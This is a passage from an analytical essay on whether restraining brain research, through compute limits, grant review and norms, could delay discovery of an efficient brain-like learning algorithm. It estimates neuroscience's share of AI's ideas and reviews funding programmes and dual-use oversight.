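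A limit on loss, unlike a limit on computation, would still apply to a company that found a way to train with far less computation. But it relies on developers to test their models and report the results, so it wouldn't catch someone training in private. It also wouldn't apply to a brain-like system that didn't learn by predicting text.

### How long limits on computation would work

These rates give a rough estimate of E, the number of years until ordinary progress makes chip controls useless. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train today, and governments prohibit training runs above 10^24. The limit stops working once training becomes 1,000 times more efficient, which takes about ten halvings of the compute required.

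| Source of the rate | Computation halves every | Limit works for |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate Barnett cites (60 times a year) | 2 months | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| Patel and Han, both gains combined | 13 months | 11 years |

Under the central estimate, strong hardware controls might be ready just as the limit stopped working, because Ansari's figures suggest that chips that count their own operations would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. Governments could lower the limit as training came to need less computation, but each reduction would cover more ordinary businesses and universities. The limit might last longer than the table suggests, because gains that appear only in large runs wouldn't help someone who has to stay below 10^24. It would last less time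 if the 2026 drop in loss turns out to reflect better algorithms and not only bigger runs.

None of these rates can predict D, the time until someone finds an efficient learning algorithm. They are averages over many small improvements to methods that companies already use, whereas a single discovery that saved a factor of 1,000 would equal 6.6 years of this progress at once. Even ordinary progress can be hard to predict. Extending OpenAI's line in January 2026 would have given a fall in loss of less than 0.02 by November, but by METR's fit the loss fell by about 0.12.

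The gap between people and machines shows that learning from far fewer words is possible, but it can't be used to predict when someone will work out how to make a machine do it. The measurements might not give any warning either, since Byrnes expects a brain-like system to look useless until its developers have almost finished it.

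## Where AI's main ideas have come from

The delay that restraint on brain research could cause depends heavily on s, the neuroscience share. Nobody can measure s directly, but the history of the ideas AI already uses lets us estimate it roughly.

People disagree about where AI's main ideas came from. Fellous and colleagues say that engineers based convolutional networks, temporal-difference learning and the attention mechanism in transformers each on a specific finding in neuroscience. That description fits some of these ideas much better than others.

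### Six ideas and their origins

Of AI's main ideas, the artificial neuron has the best claim to have come from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described a neuron as a unit that fires when the excitation it receives reaches a threshold. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts that they then proved that networks of these units can express logical statements. For example, a unit with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if its threshold is one. Neuroscience was not the only source of the idea, as *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* notes that Alan Turing's work on computation had inspired the pair.

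Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, are more loosely based on the brain. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex each respond to light in one small region of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network on this pattern in 1980, and Yann LeCun's group trained a practical version to read handwritten digits in 1989. The design applies the same small filter at every position in an image. A filter of three by three pixels has nine weights to learn, whereas separate filters for 10,000 positions would have 90,000. This reduction rests on an assumption that Hubel and Wiesel's data contradicted, since they had found that the regions differ in size and shape from cell to cell. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* also credits signal processing and better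 optimisation methods.

Temporal-difference learning is a way of learning to predict reward. After each step, the learner calculates an error,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where V is the future reward it predicts, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. It then shifts the earlier prediction in the direction of the error. Suppose that a monkey hears a bell and then gets juice worth 1. At first it predicts nothing, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. Once the bell makes it expect the juice, the juice causes no error and the surprise comes at the bell instead. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that some dopamine neurons behave much like this.

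Richard Sutton had published the general method, temporal-difference learning, nine years earlier. He and Andrew Barto knew the research on animal learning well, and in 1981 they published a model of how animals learn associations, but it didn't contain the algorithm. They found the algorithm by working out what problem a learning machine had to solve, and in 1990 they used it to explain largely the same animal data. Even Fellous and colleagues say the two men arrived at the signal independently. Psychology loosely inspired the method, which neuroscience later confirmed.

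Experience replay, in which a system stores past experiences and trains on them again, has a similar history. Long-Ji Lin described it for reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before the best-known report of the hippocampus replaying experiences in sleeping rats. DeepMind made the method famous in 2013 with its Atari system, and its researchers have credited theories about how the brain's memory systems work together. Neuroscience may have encouraged them to use replay, but Lin, an engineer, had already described it.

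Backpropagation is the standard procedure for training a neural network. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. The psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, popularized it in 1986, although mathematicians and engineers had developed versions of it in the 1970s. It didn't come from neuroscience, and neuroscientists haven't confirmed that the brain uses it. Its usual form sends errors back through exact copies of the forward connections, and nobody has found such copies in the cortex. How the cortex learns without them is a large part of the puzzle that Byrnes hopes people won't solve soon.

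Attention is the most disputed case. A transformer scores each token's similarity to other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) cites attention in image models as evidence that neuroscience still contributes to progress in machine learning, and Fellous and colleagues link attention to the cortex's need to ration its processing. But a standard transformer doesn't ration processing. It compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Researchers introduced the mechanism in 2014 to help translation programs refer back to the original sentence. *Counterfactual Reasoning* denies that anyone derived it from brain circuits, and the resemblance does seem to be mostly in the name.

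### What researchers cite

In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined papers from 1950 onwards. They found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. They also describe the field as relying less on psychology and cognitive science over time.

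A newer analysis, *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), found that the connection between the two fields is real and gaining momentum, though "narrow and tool-heavy". The two results are compatible, because the number of AI papers that draw on neuroscience can rise while their share of a fast-growing field falls. One of two replies in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section calls the rising number a substantial footprint, but the share matters more for estimating s.

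The other reply is that citations miss the people who carried ideas between the fields. This is fair, since few people cite what they learned as students. Hinton studied experimental psychology, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. But a policy that began now couldn't affect what today's leading researchers already know.

Plenty of joint work also uses AI to study the brain. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) analysed 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020 and found AI terms in the titles or abstracts of 26,374, about 3%. Interest in AI was greatest in research on neurodegenerative disease, and techniques that worked in one part of neuroscience rarely spread to others.

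The vision researcher James DiCarlo gave an example at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024). Anatomists had spent decades mapping the connections between visual areas in monkeys without explaining how those areas process an image. Around 2013, his group tuned artificial networks to recognise objects, and these networks became the best available models of that part of the brain. A funder who counted all such collaborations as possible routes to a new learning algorithm would greatly overestimate s.

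### Does AI still need neuroscience?

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) gives the basic argument for drawing on neuroscience to build AI. The space of possible designs for a general AI is vast and probably contains very few that work, so it makes sense to look closely at the brain, the only design known to work. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues, proposes a large-scale research programme to identify the principles of biological intelligence and build them into computers and robots, starting with how animals move through and act on the world. It argues that neuroscientists have collected an enormous amount of knowledge that AI researchers aren't using, because too few people understand both fields.

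In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador argues that people want machines that closely match human abilities, and that only something structured like a brain will do that. He answers the common objection that aeroplanes fly without flapping by noting that a plane is faster than a bird but can't dive into water to catch a fish. Language models have since weakened his argument, because they write essays and prove theorems with a design that takes little from the brain. It remains more persuasive for physical skill and for learning from little data, where people are still far ahead.

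Zador, though, thinks animals learn quickly mainly because their genes give them highly structured brains at birth, rather than because of a clever learning algorithm. This is nearly the opposite of Byrnes's view of the cortex. If Zador is right, discouraging work on the cortex's learning rules would restrain the wrong research.

The best-known argument on the other side is Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their systems, and general methods with more computation eventually beat those systems. At the National Academies workshop, Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist at Baylor College of Medicine, drew on the essay to argue that engineers no longer need neuroscience experiments to build powerful AI, only more data and computing power. He also wanted grant reviewers to be sceptical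 of applicants who promise that an experiment will advance AI.

Sutton's lesson is less of a problem for Byrnes than it seems, because Sutton objects to building in the contents of human minds, such as rules of grammar or chess strategy, and recommends general methods that can learn these things. The learning algorithm that Byrnes thinks the cortex runs would be such a method. Patel also accepted that the brain's ability to learn from fewer examples interests AI researchers, and that studying it could lead to more efficient algorithms.

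Speed is a more serious difficulty. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that AI improves at the pace of computer hardware while neuroscience advances slowly. An engineer can test an idea overnight, but recording from enough neurons to test a theory of the cortex may take years. Digital computers also allow operations that neurons can't easily perform, so engineers have more designs to choose from than evolution did.

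Turning a finding into a program is hard too. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou says that such attempts often bring only marginal gains, and that neuroscience mostly gives AI researchers ideas about what to attempt, not how to do it. Everyone already knows that people learn from little data, so if Zhou is right, neuroscience has already made its main contribution to this problem by showing that a solution exists.

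The record might still understate what neuroscience could contribute in future. *What comes after transformers?* (2024) reports limited success with one prominent feature of the brain, the feedback loops through which a neuron can send signals back to the neuron that signalled it. It says the main obstacle to using neuroscience in AI is that scientists know too little about the brain. Better brain maps and recordings could change that. Neuroscience can also help by confirming ideas that engineers already have. If engineers had 50 candidate algorithms and neuroscientists found that the cortex uses one of them, the engineers would know which one to focus on.

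### Testing the brain-inspired label

Researchers have attributed the performance of some recent AI systems to ideas from the brain. An ablation test can check this claim by removing or replacing one part of a system and measuring how much worse it performs.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in 2025, is the best-known case. It has only 27 million weights, and its developers trained it on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. It consists of two linked networks, a slow one for abstract planning and a fast one for details, that pass information back and forth. The developers compared them to brain regions that work at different speeds. They reported that the model scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles that test whether a system can work out a rule from a few examples. Some far larger language models of the time scored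 lower.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 32% on puzzles it keeps hidden, which is still impressive for such a small model. It then replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored within about five percentage points of the original without any special tuning. Much more of the performance came from an outer loop in which the model repeatedly improves its own answer. The first such pass added 13 points. The model also depended heavily on training with the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles. When the foundation trained it on those alone, it still reached 31% on the public set, compared with 41% when the training also included other puzzles.

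Later in 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung replaced the pair of networks with a single one of about seven million weights and dropped the biological justification. This Tiny Recursive Model scored about 45% on the same benchmark. Any resemblance between its outer loop and feedback in the brain is too weak a reason to call the model brain-inspired, because almost any program that repeats a step would then qualify.

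SpikingBrain, which a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025, uses units that send signals resembling the brief electrical pulses of neurons. The team reported results comparable to those of ordinary open models after training on about 150 billion tokens. But they built the smaller version by converting Qwen2.5, a conventional language model that Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 120 times as many. The smaller version inherited most of what it knew from Qwen2.5, so its low token count doesn't show a large gain in sample efficiency.

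Two systems aren't a fair sample, and neither result rules out a brain-inspired method that works. But they are a reason not to estimate s from the number of papers or companies that use the label "brain-inspired". A funder that restricted projects with that label could stop a lot of research without much reducing the chance of a discovery.

### AI systems as discoverers

AI systems, rather than neuroscientists or human programmers, might find an efficient learning algorithm. Byrnes doubted that language models would, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he compared them to search engines and programming libraries. He also wasn't sure it mattered who made the discovery, because his concern was what would happen afterward. It matters a lot for a policy of restraint, because all three levers work only on people.

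One of Byrnes's examples now counts against him. He argued that money need not bring discovery, and doubted that even billions of dollars of company spending would necessarily have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but says that Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The problem had been open since 1859, so it still supports Byrnes's point that a valuable idea can go undiscovered for a long time. But Claude's part in the proof is much harder to reconcile with his comparison of language models to search engines.

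Finding a learning algorithm differs from proving a theorem, where a computer can check every line of the proof. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system looks useless until it is nearly finished, an AI searching for one would get little sign that it was getting closer. But he also thinks such a system would need very little computation, so AI agents could try out thousands of small versions.

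Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given different accounts of how far AI has taken over their research, but they measured different things. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. AI can do much of the work on a project while people still choose which projects are worth doing, and finding a new learning algorithm probably depends more on that choice than on the rest of the work.

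Even so, any contribution from AI systems lowers s. If they eventually added as much to the yearly chance of discovery as all human researchers together, brain research's share of the total would halve. AI systems could also search published neuroscience papers for clues far more thoroughly than any person, and s excludes discoveries made that way.

### An estimate of the neuroscience share

The shares of credit below are rough judgements of how much each of the six ideas depended on findings about the brain.

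| Idea | What neuroscience did | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | Supplied the idea | 0.8 |
| Convolutional networks | Inspired them loosely | 0.4 |
| Experience replay | Encouraged its later use | 0.2 |
| Temporal-difference learning | Confirmed it afterwards | 0.1 |
| Backpropagation | Very little | 0 |
| Attention and transformers | Very little | 0 |

The average for these six ideas is 0.25, which is probably too high because most of the credit belongs to ideas from before 1990 and because people tend to discuss these six for their supposed links to the brain. Modern AI relies just as much on ideas with no such link, including residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and the Adam method of adjusting weights. Adding six ideas without a link to the brain would halve the average to about 0.13.

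But the discovery in question may not resemble past ones, because it concerns something brains do and machines don't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Byrnes is right about the cortex, and that brain research would account for half of the yearly chance of discovery if he is right and 5% if he isn't. If the yearly chance is the same in both cases, s averages 0.14. If AI systems came to contribute as much as all human researchers, s would fall to 0.07, and it would fall further if the restraint covered only some of the relevant research, as any voluntary policy would.

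A reasonable range for s is therefore about 0.05 to 0.3, and 0.1 is a sensible single guess. Someone defending a value of 0.5 would have to believe both that the missing idea lies in how the cortex learns and that new brain research is as likely to find it as everyone else combined, including AI systems that have read all the old research.

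## What grants show about separating medical neuroscience from learning research

A funder that wants to restrain research on how the brain learns has to identify which projects to refuse without cutting those that treat disease. Some projects are easy to classify, but much neuroscience helps both to explain learning and to treat disease, and the largest public programmes fund it partly for that reason.

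### What the large programmes pay for

The US BRAIN Initiative is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. It had spent more than $3.5 billion by August 2025 (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains*, 2025). After steep cuts, its 2025 budget was $321 million (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*), about 0.7% of NIH's $47 billion total (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

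Much of the money goes to basic research that isn't tied to any disease. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, by Bader, Bingham and colleagues, reviews about $1 billion of grants for research on brain circuits from 2014 to 2023. Large teams received about $400 million and smaller projects slightly less. Research on people with electrodes in their brains received about $100 million, and theories, models and mathematical methods received $65 million. These categories are based on project size and method, so they don't show how much went to research on learning and how much to research on innate drives. Judging by their names, the "Learning to Learn" and "Mouse Visual Cortex" teams seem to study the learning parts of the brain, while "Oxytocin Group" and "almost Anything But Cortex" seem closer to what Byrnes wants.

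NIH also has a computer system that sorts its grants into publicly reported spending categories. Bader and colleagues found that the best match for the circuits programme was "Neurosciences Research", which also includes molecular biology and research on particular diseases. A funder that wanted to separate learning research from medical neuroscience would need a new category.

NIH's current plans would make it harder to separate medical neuroscience from learning research. One of the four priorities in its 2025 roadmap is brain-inspired AI research, including "more brain-like AI models" and tools for building synaptic plasticity into machines. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* (2026) is a call for projects in which biology informs the design of computers and computers help explain the brain, so an applicant who kept the two apart wouldn't qualify. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York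 University, questioned how much NIH could add in this area when industry already spends so much, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers 'dream big' amid shifts in leadership, funding*.

A stated medical purpose doesn't help separate medical neuroscience from learning research either, because nearly every project has one. When the Department of Health and Human Services (2026) invited applications for circuit research in August, it gave treating and curing brain disorders as the ultimate goal.

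*The governance of dual-use research in the EU* (Ulnicane, 2020) reports that the European Union spent €3.1 billion on neuroscience from 2007 to 2013 and another €3.2 billion by November 2018. About €400 million of EU money went to the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and involved more than 500 scientists and engineers. It had separate divisions for medical informatics, brain simulation, neuromorphic computing and robotics. A funder could have cut one division and kept another, but the divisions didn't separate medical research from learning research. For example, French hospitals have tested a brain simulation as a guide for epilepsy surgery.

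China's national brain project began in 2021 with about 5 billion yuan (roughly $750 million) for five years. Its planners call it "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on how the brain produces thought, and the wings are work on brain disease and brain-inspired computing. Cutting the computing wing would leave in place the basic research that both wings depend on. Japan's Brain/MINDS programme, which started in 2014 with about ¥40 billion for ten years, is easier to classify as medical because it mapped the brains of marmosets, small monkeys, mainly to understand human brain disorders.

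### The 2024 NeuroAI workshop

In November 2024, NIH held a two-day workshop on brain-inspired AI that 193 people attended in person and 1,749 online. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024) describes several possible health uses. Low-power chips could run medical implants, and devices could adjust treatment to a patient's brain activity. Models that link brain circuits to behaviour might help explain neurological disorders.

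The National Science Foundation, the US energy and defence departments, and the Simons and OpenGPU foundations also sent representatives. Their shared interests included cybersecurity and machines that keep learning in extreme or unknown conditions. A researcher whom NIH turned down for working on learning might therefore find another sponsor.

Much of the discussion of efficiency was about electricity. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* says an important goal is to understand how a brain does so much on the power of a light bulb. As with neuromorphic chips, an answer might not reduce the data or computation that training needs. The winner of the poster competition used machine learning to study how the brain produces aggression, an innate drive. All of this counts as brain-inspired AI research, so a funder who restricted the whole field would stop a lot of work that has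 little to do with learning algorithms.

### Three areas where disease and learning research meet

In the learning rule for predictors described earlier, the change in a connection equals the speed of learning, η, times an error, times a neuron's activity. Disease can alter any of these quantities, and a doctor wants to know which one has gone wrong and how to correct it. A programmer can already set them to any value but doesn't know the rule the cortex uses, which is probably much more complicated than this one.

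**Synaptic plasticity and dementia.** Synaptic plasticity is the strengthening and weakening of connections between neurons. In 2008, Ganesh Shankar and colleagues took small clumps of amyloid protein from the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's disease and applied them to slices of rodent hippocampus. The clumps blocked the usual strengthening, which is roughly like lowering η. Findings like this support treatments that remove amyloid, but they offer little to someone designing an AI. One such treatment, the antibody lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial of about 1,800 people.

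A 2017 discovery by Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues might offer more. They found that a neuron in a mouse's hippocampus can come to represent a place after a single burst of activity, which strengthens inputs active several seconds before or after it. This is a clue to how animals learn from one experience. It may also matter for dementia, which often damages the hippocampus early. Both studies measured how connections in a rodent's hippocampus change, so a rule based on topic or brain region would treat them alike.

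In Parkinson's disease, neurons that produce dopamine die. Doctors have replaced the missing dopamine with the drug levodopa since the 1960s, long before anyone linked dopamine to prediction errors. Learning research later offered a possible partial explanation for why some patients on dopamine-like drugs start gambling compulsively. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that patients learned better from good outcomes when they were on medication and better from bad outcomes when they were off it.

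David Redish applied temporal-difference learning to addiction in the same year. With an ordinary reward, the prediction error shrinks to zero once the brain fully expects the reward. Redish proposed that cocaine adds an amount of dopamine, D, that expectation cannot cancel. If D is 0.2 and the brain corrects its prediction by half the error each time, the drug's predicted value rises by 0.1 with every dose and never levels off. Later experiments on rats contradicted one of the model's predictions, but the model shows how researchers can use a learning rule to propose an explanation for a disease.

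None of this gave AI a new algorithm, since AI researchers already had temporal-difference learning. A more useful finding for AI would be how the brain gets a dopamine signal to change the right connections among trillions. Some medical work in this area carries no risk of revealing this. At the National Academies workshop, one speaker described using AI to predict the progression of Parkinson's disease from patients' health records. Another suggested measuring loss of pleasure by fitting a learning model to how people play a video game with rewards.

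An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor translates the activity of neurons into movement, and the person has to learn to use it. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues changed this translation for monkeys. The animals adapted within hours if the new version used patterns in which their neurons already fired together, but mostly failed if it required new patterns. Engineers can use this finding to design implants that patients will find easy to learn, and theorists can use it to rule out explanations of how the cortex changes.

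Some people recovering from a stroke now have a device that stimulates the vagus nerve in the neck while they practise moving an arm. In a trial of 108 people published in 2021, 47% of those who received the stimulation improved by a meaningful amount, compared with 24% of those who received a sham version. The pulses probably release chemicals that cause the brain to keep its most recent changes. Doctors need to know when to send a pulse and how strong to make it, but building a learning algorithm would require knowing how each connection in the brain uses the signal. The device helps patients even though nobody knows this, just as levodopa did, so restricting research on how connections use the signal wouldn't necessarily delay treatments, though it might delay better ones.

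### Sorting six grants

The six projects below are invented but resemble work that funders often support. The last one is based on NIH's *Theories, Models and Methods for Analysis of Complex Data from the Brain*, a programme whose grants usually provide $150,000 to $350,000 a year in direct costs. The other columns apply three criteria a funder might use to decide what to restrict.

| Project | Who would mainly benefit | Describes circuits or learning rules? | Produces code? | Tested on machine-learning tasks? |
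|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug trial:** test whether an antibody slows early Alzheimer's disease in 600 people | Patients | No | No | No |
| **Synapse study:** find out which of two compounds protects mouse synapses from amyloid | Patients | No | No | No |
| **Infant cries:** trace the hypothalamic circuit that makes mother mice respond to crying pups, to help understand postnatal depression | Patients, and designers of AI motives | Yes | Yes | No |
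| **Stroke device:** build a stimulator that learns to recognise successful arm movements, and compare its software with others on a public benchmark | Patients | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Cocaine study:** record dopamine across the striatum as rats learn to seek cocaine, and find the learning rule that fits best | Patients and AI developers | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Cortex theory:** propose how the layers of the cortex tell each connection to change, and check in simulation whether this reproduces recordings from mice; possible relevance to autism | AI developers | Yes | Yes | No |

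The level of description is the best criterion for separating medical neuroscience from learning research. It picks out the cortex theory and the cocaine study, but also the study of infant cries, which Byrnes would want to fund first. A funder could fix that by exempting research on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The criterion would still miss some important work, such as Bittner and Magee's project, which a reviewer might have classified as cell biology because they recorded from individual neurons.

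Whether a project produces code is a poor test for separating medical neuroscience from learning research, because most neuroscientists write software. The researchers studying infant cries would need a program to track the mice. Bader and colleagues found that some of the most popular software from the theory grants processes microscope recordings of active neurons. A theorist could also avoid a restriction on code by publishing only equations, which a programmer or an AI system could turn into code.

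Testing on machine-learning tasks is the worst of the three criteria. It picks out only the stroke device, which uses ordinary pattern recognition, and misses the cortex theory, whose author compares it with recordings from mice. It would also discourage researchers from running the tests most likely to show that a method was dangerous. Combining the criteria doesn't help much, because no project meets all three and four of the six meet at least one.

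A better question is whether a result would show a programmer how the learning parts of the brain determine which connections to change. The cortex theory clearly would, and the cocaine study might. Answering this takes expert judgement, and experts may disagree, but a funder could measure how often by having reviewers sort the same projects independently. The circuits programme made 259 awards to teams and smaller projects in its first ten years, few enough for a panel to read every abstract. The funder could then check whether machine-learning researchers had cited the projects the reviewers flagged more than the rest.

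NIH could limit strict review to the theory grants, which cost about $6.5 million a year. This would affect very little medical research, though it would miss the cocaine study. NIH's *Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Funding Policies and Considerations* lists four factors, which are scientific merit, relevance to the programme, the balance of the portfolio, and available money. It does not list the risk of misuse. Officials who wanted more research on innate drives could probably justify it as a matter of balance.

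### How the Human Brain Project handled dual-use questions

The Human Brain Project spent years asking neuroscientists how others might misuse their work. EU rules limited the project to research with a civilian purpose. The EU also asked about dual use, which usually means that research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. But the EU took its definition from export controls, where the term covers goods, software and technology with possible military uses. According to Ulnicane, who helped run the project's work on misuse, many basic scientists read this definition and concluded that the question didn't apply to them.

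The project's ethics team began working on a broader approach in 2015. The team drew on a consultation of 2,289 people in 12 countries, described in the Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use*, and the work led to a 2018 report by Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues, *Opinion on 'Responsible Dual Use'*. The report covers political, security, intelligence and military uses of brain research that could threaten people's health, safety or peace. Its examples include enhanced soldiers and autonomous weapons. An efficient learning algorithm doesn't fit this approach well, because a company could cause a disaster with one while trying to build something useful.

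In December 2018 the project set up a working group, which met for about an hour every two months. A representative of each division wrote a one-page assessment of ethical risks every year. *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* (Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles, 2023), written by three people involved, reports that researchers often called misuse very unlikely or said that anything can be misused. Surveys tended to find no problems. Some researchers may have worried that an honest answer would harm their own work. A funder who relied on applicants to say whether their research was risky would probably get similar answers.

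Small workshops went better. The ethics team chose laboratories whose work seemed most likely to cause concern and invited about 20 people to each meeting. Participants were promised confidentiality and discussed science-fiction scenarios loosely based on their research. Afterwards, some research teams changed how they reported risks. But preparation took so long that the ethics team could not hold workshops at every one of the project's more than 100 laboratories.

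The working group refused to produce a checklist because it thought the risks of early research become clear only through continued discussion. That is reasonable, but a funder has to decide on an application before most of that discussion can happen. In *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues (2023) write that they made some researchers more aware of these issues, but that the Human Brain Project still needed ways for such work to influence its priorities. They don't mention any research they redirected, though they had good reason to include an example when assessing their own efforts.

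### The cost of each mistake

*Inventing the Future of Neuroscience*, from the NIH's National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), says that one in three people will have a brain disorder, and that these disorders cost the United States $1.5 trillion a year. That is more than a quarter of what the country spends on health care, so the figure probably includes lost work as well as treatment.

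Suppose a new treatment would cut this cost by 1%, or $15 billion a year, and restricting a project would delay the treatment by two years. The expected cost of the restriction is $30 billion times the chance that the project would have led to the treatment. If that chance is 1 in 10 for the drug trial, 1 in 1,000 for the cocaine study and 1 in 10,000 for the cortex theory, the expected costs are $3 billion, $30 million and $3 million.

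The other mistake is to fund a project that helps someone find the learning algorithm. With the earlier values of 0.05 for λ and 0.1 for s, brain research adds 0.005 to the yearly chance of a discovery. If 500 projects share this equally, each adds 0.00003 over a three-year grant. If other people would do half of any restricted research anyway, refusing one project lowers the chance by 0.000015. The table assumes that the cocaine study has an average chance of contributing to a discovery and the cortex theory has ten times that chance.

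| Project | Expected health cost of restricting it | Reduction in the chance of discovery | Restriction is worthwhile if an earlier discovery does more harm than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex theory | $3 million | 0.00015 | $20 billion |
| Cocaine study | $30 million | 0.000015 | $2 trillion |
| Drug trial | $3 billion | About zero | Restriction is never worthwhile |

The last column includes only the extra harm from finding the algorithm sooner, since someone may well find it later anyway. People who think an early discovery could kill billions would restrict both the cortex theory and the cocaine study, while those who expect it mainly to make useful AI cheaper would restrict neither. For people between these views, it matters a great deal whether a reviewer can tell the two apart.

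These probabilities are all invented, and the thresholds change in proportion to them. If the cortex theory were as likely as the cocaine study to lead to a treatment, its threshold would be $200 billion. But the drug trial and the cortex theory are so far apart that the numbers would have to be badly wrong to reverse their order. Blocking one drug trial by mistake would harm patients ten times as much as refusing 100 cortex theories. A funder should therefore exempt anything close to treating patients, even if that lets through a few projects that reveal something about learning.

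## What brain-inspired AI researchers say they are trying to build

A norm works only if researchers accept it, while a funder can turn down a project even if the applicant disagrees with the reasons. Some researchers in brain-inspired AI want to make AI safer, and many want it to learn from less data and use less energy. Few have written about what might go wrong if they succeed.

### A roadmap for safety

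Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, give the most detailed plan for using neuroscience to make AI safer. Mineault works at the Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience, and his coauthors include Zador and Marblestone. Mineault and his colleagues think AI designers could learn from how people cooperate and explore the world safely. They accept that people also fight wars and favour their own group, so they want to copy only selected features of the brain.

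They prefer approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability", but they don't rate each approach by this standard. For example, their evaluation of cognitive architectures covers cost and technical difficulty but not how capable the resulting systems might become. The ratings below are rough judgements about the eight approaches they consider.

| Approach | What researchers would do | Possible gain in capability | Reason |
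|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Use methods for studying brains to examine AI models | Low | It mostly reveals how existing models work |
| Sensory models | Train networks to predict how neurons respond to images or sounds, then copy what makes perception reliable | Low | The gains so far are small and limited to perception |
| Reward functions | Work out what the brain rewards | Medium | The same signals might make AI learn faster |
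| Fine-tuning on brain data | Train AI models to match recordings of people's brains | Medium | It has already improved some models' language skills |
| Virtual animals | Train a model on an animal's brain activity and behaviour, and give it a simulated body | Medium | It might open another route to highly capable AI |
| Detailed brain simulation | Combine wiring maps with models of neurons | High, but distant | A full simulation would learn as the brain does, but mapping a human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 of today's fastest microscopes |
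| Cognitive architectures | Build AI from separate modules that reason as people do | High | It aims to reproduce what lets people learn from few examples |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI in stages that follow the order in which animals evolved their abilities | High | Its goals include data efficiency and autonomy |

Sensory models get a low rating partly because of an experiment in which Mineault and colleagues used an artificial network as a stand-in for the brain. They made the network resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input that cause a model to misread it, and then trained a second network on a small set of data. Under attack, the second network was right 45% of the time when it learned only from the first network's answers, and 62% when it also had to match the first network's internal activity. Training on examples of attacks, the standard defence,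 reached 68%, and adding activity matching to that raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Fine-tuning on brain data has so far improved models' capabilities more clearly than their safety. One group trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models got better at tasks such as recognising speech. Another group trained language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, perhaps because the group had too little data.

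The highest-rated approaches might also do a lot for safety. Engineers could inspect each module of a cognitive architecture separately. Zador, who wrote the part on the evolutionary curriculum, hopes the curriculum would produce AI whose mistakes people can anticipate, unlike an image recogniser that calls a cow a camel because the cow is standing on sand. But strictly following the authors' stated preference would mean leaving these approaches until last.

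Mineault and colleagues also want neuroscience to go faster. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years, while the computation used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. They think a well-funded effort could make the number of neurons double every two years, so that it would grow 11-fold over seven years instead of 2.5-fold.

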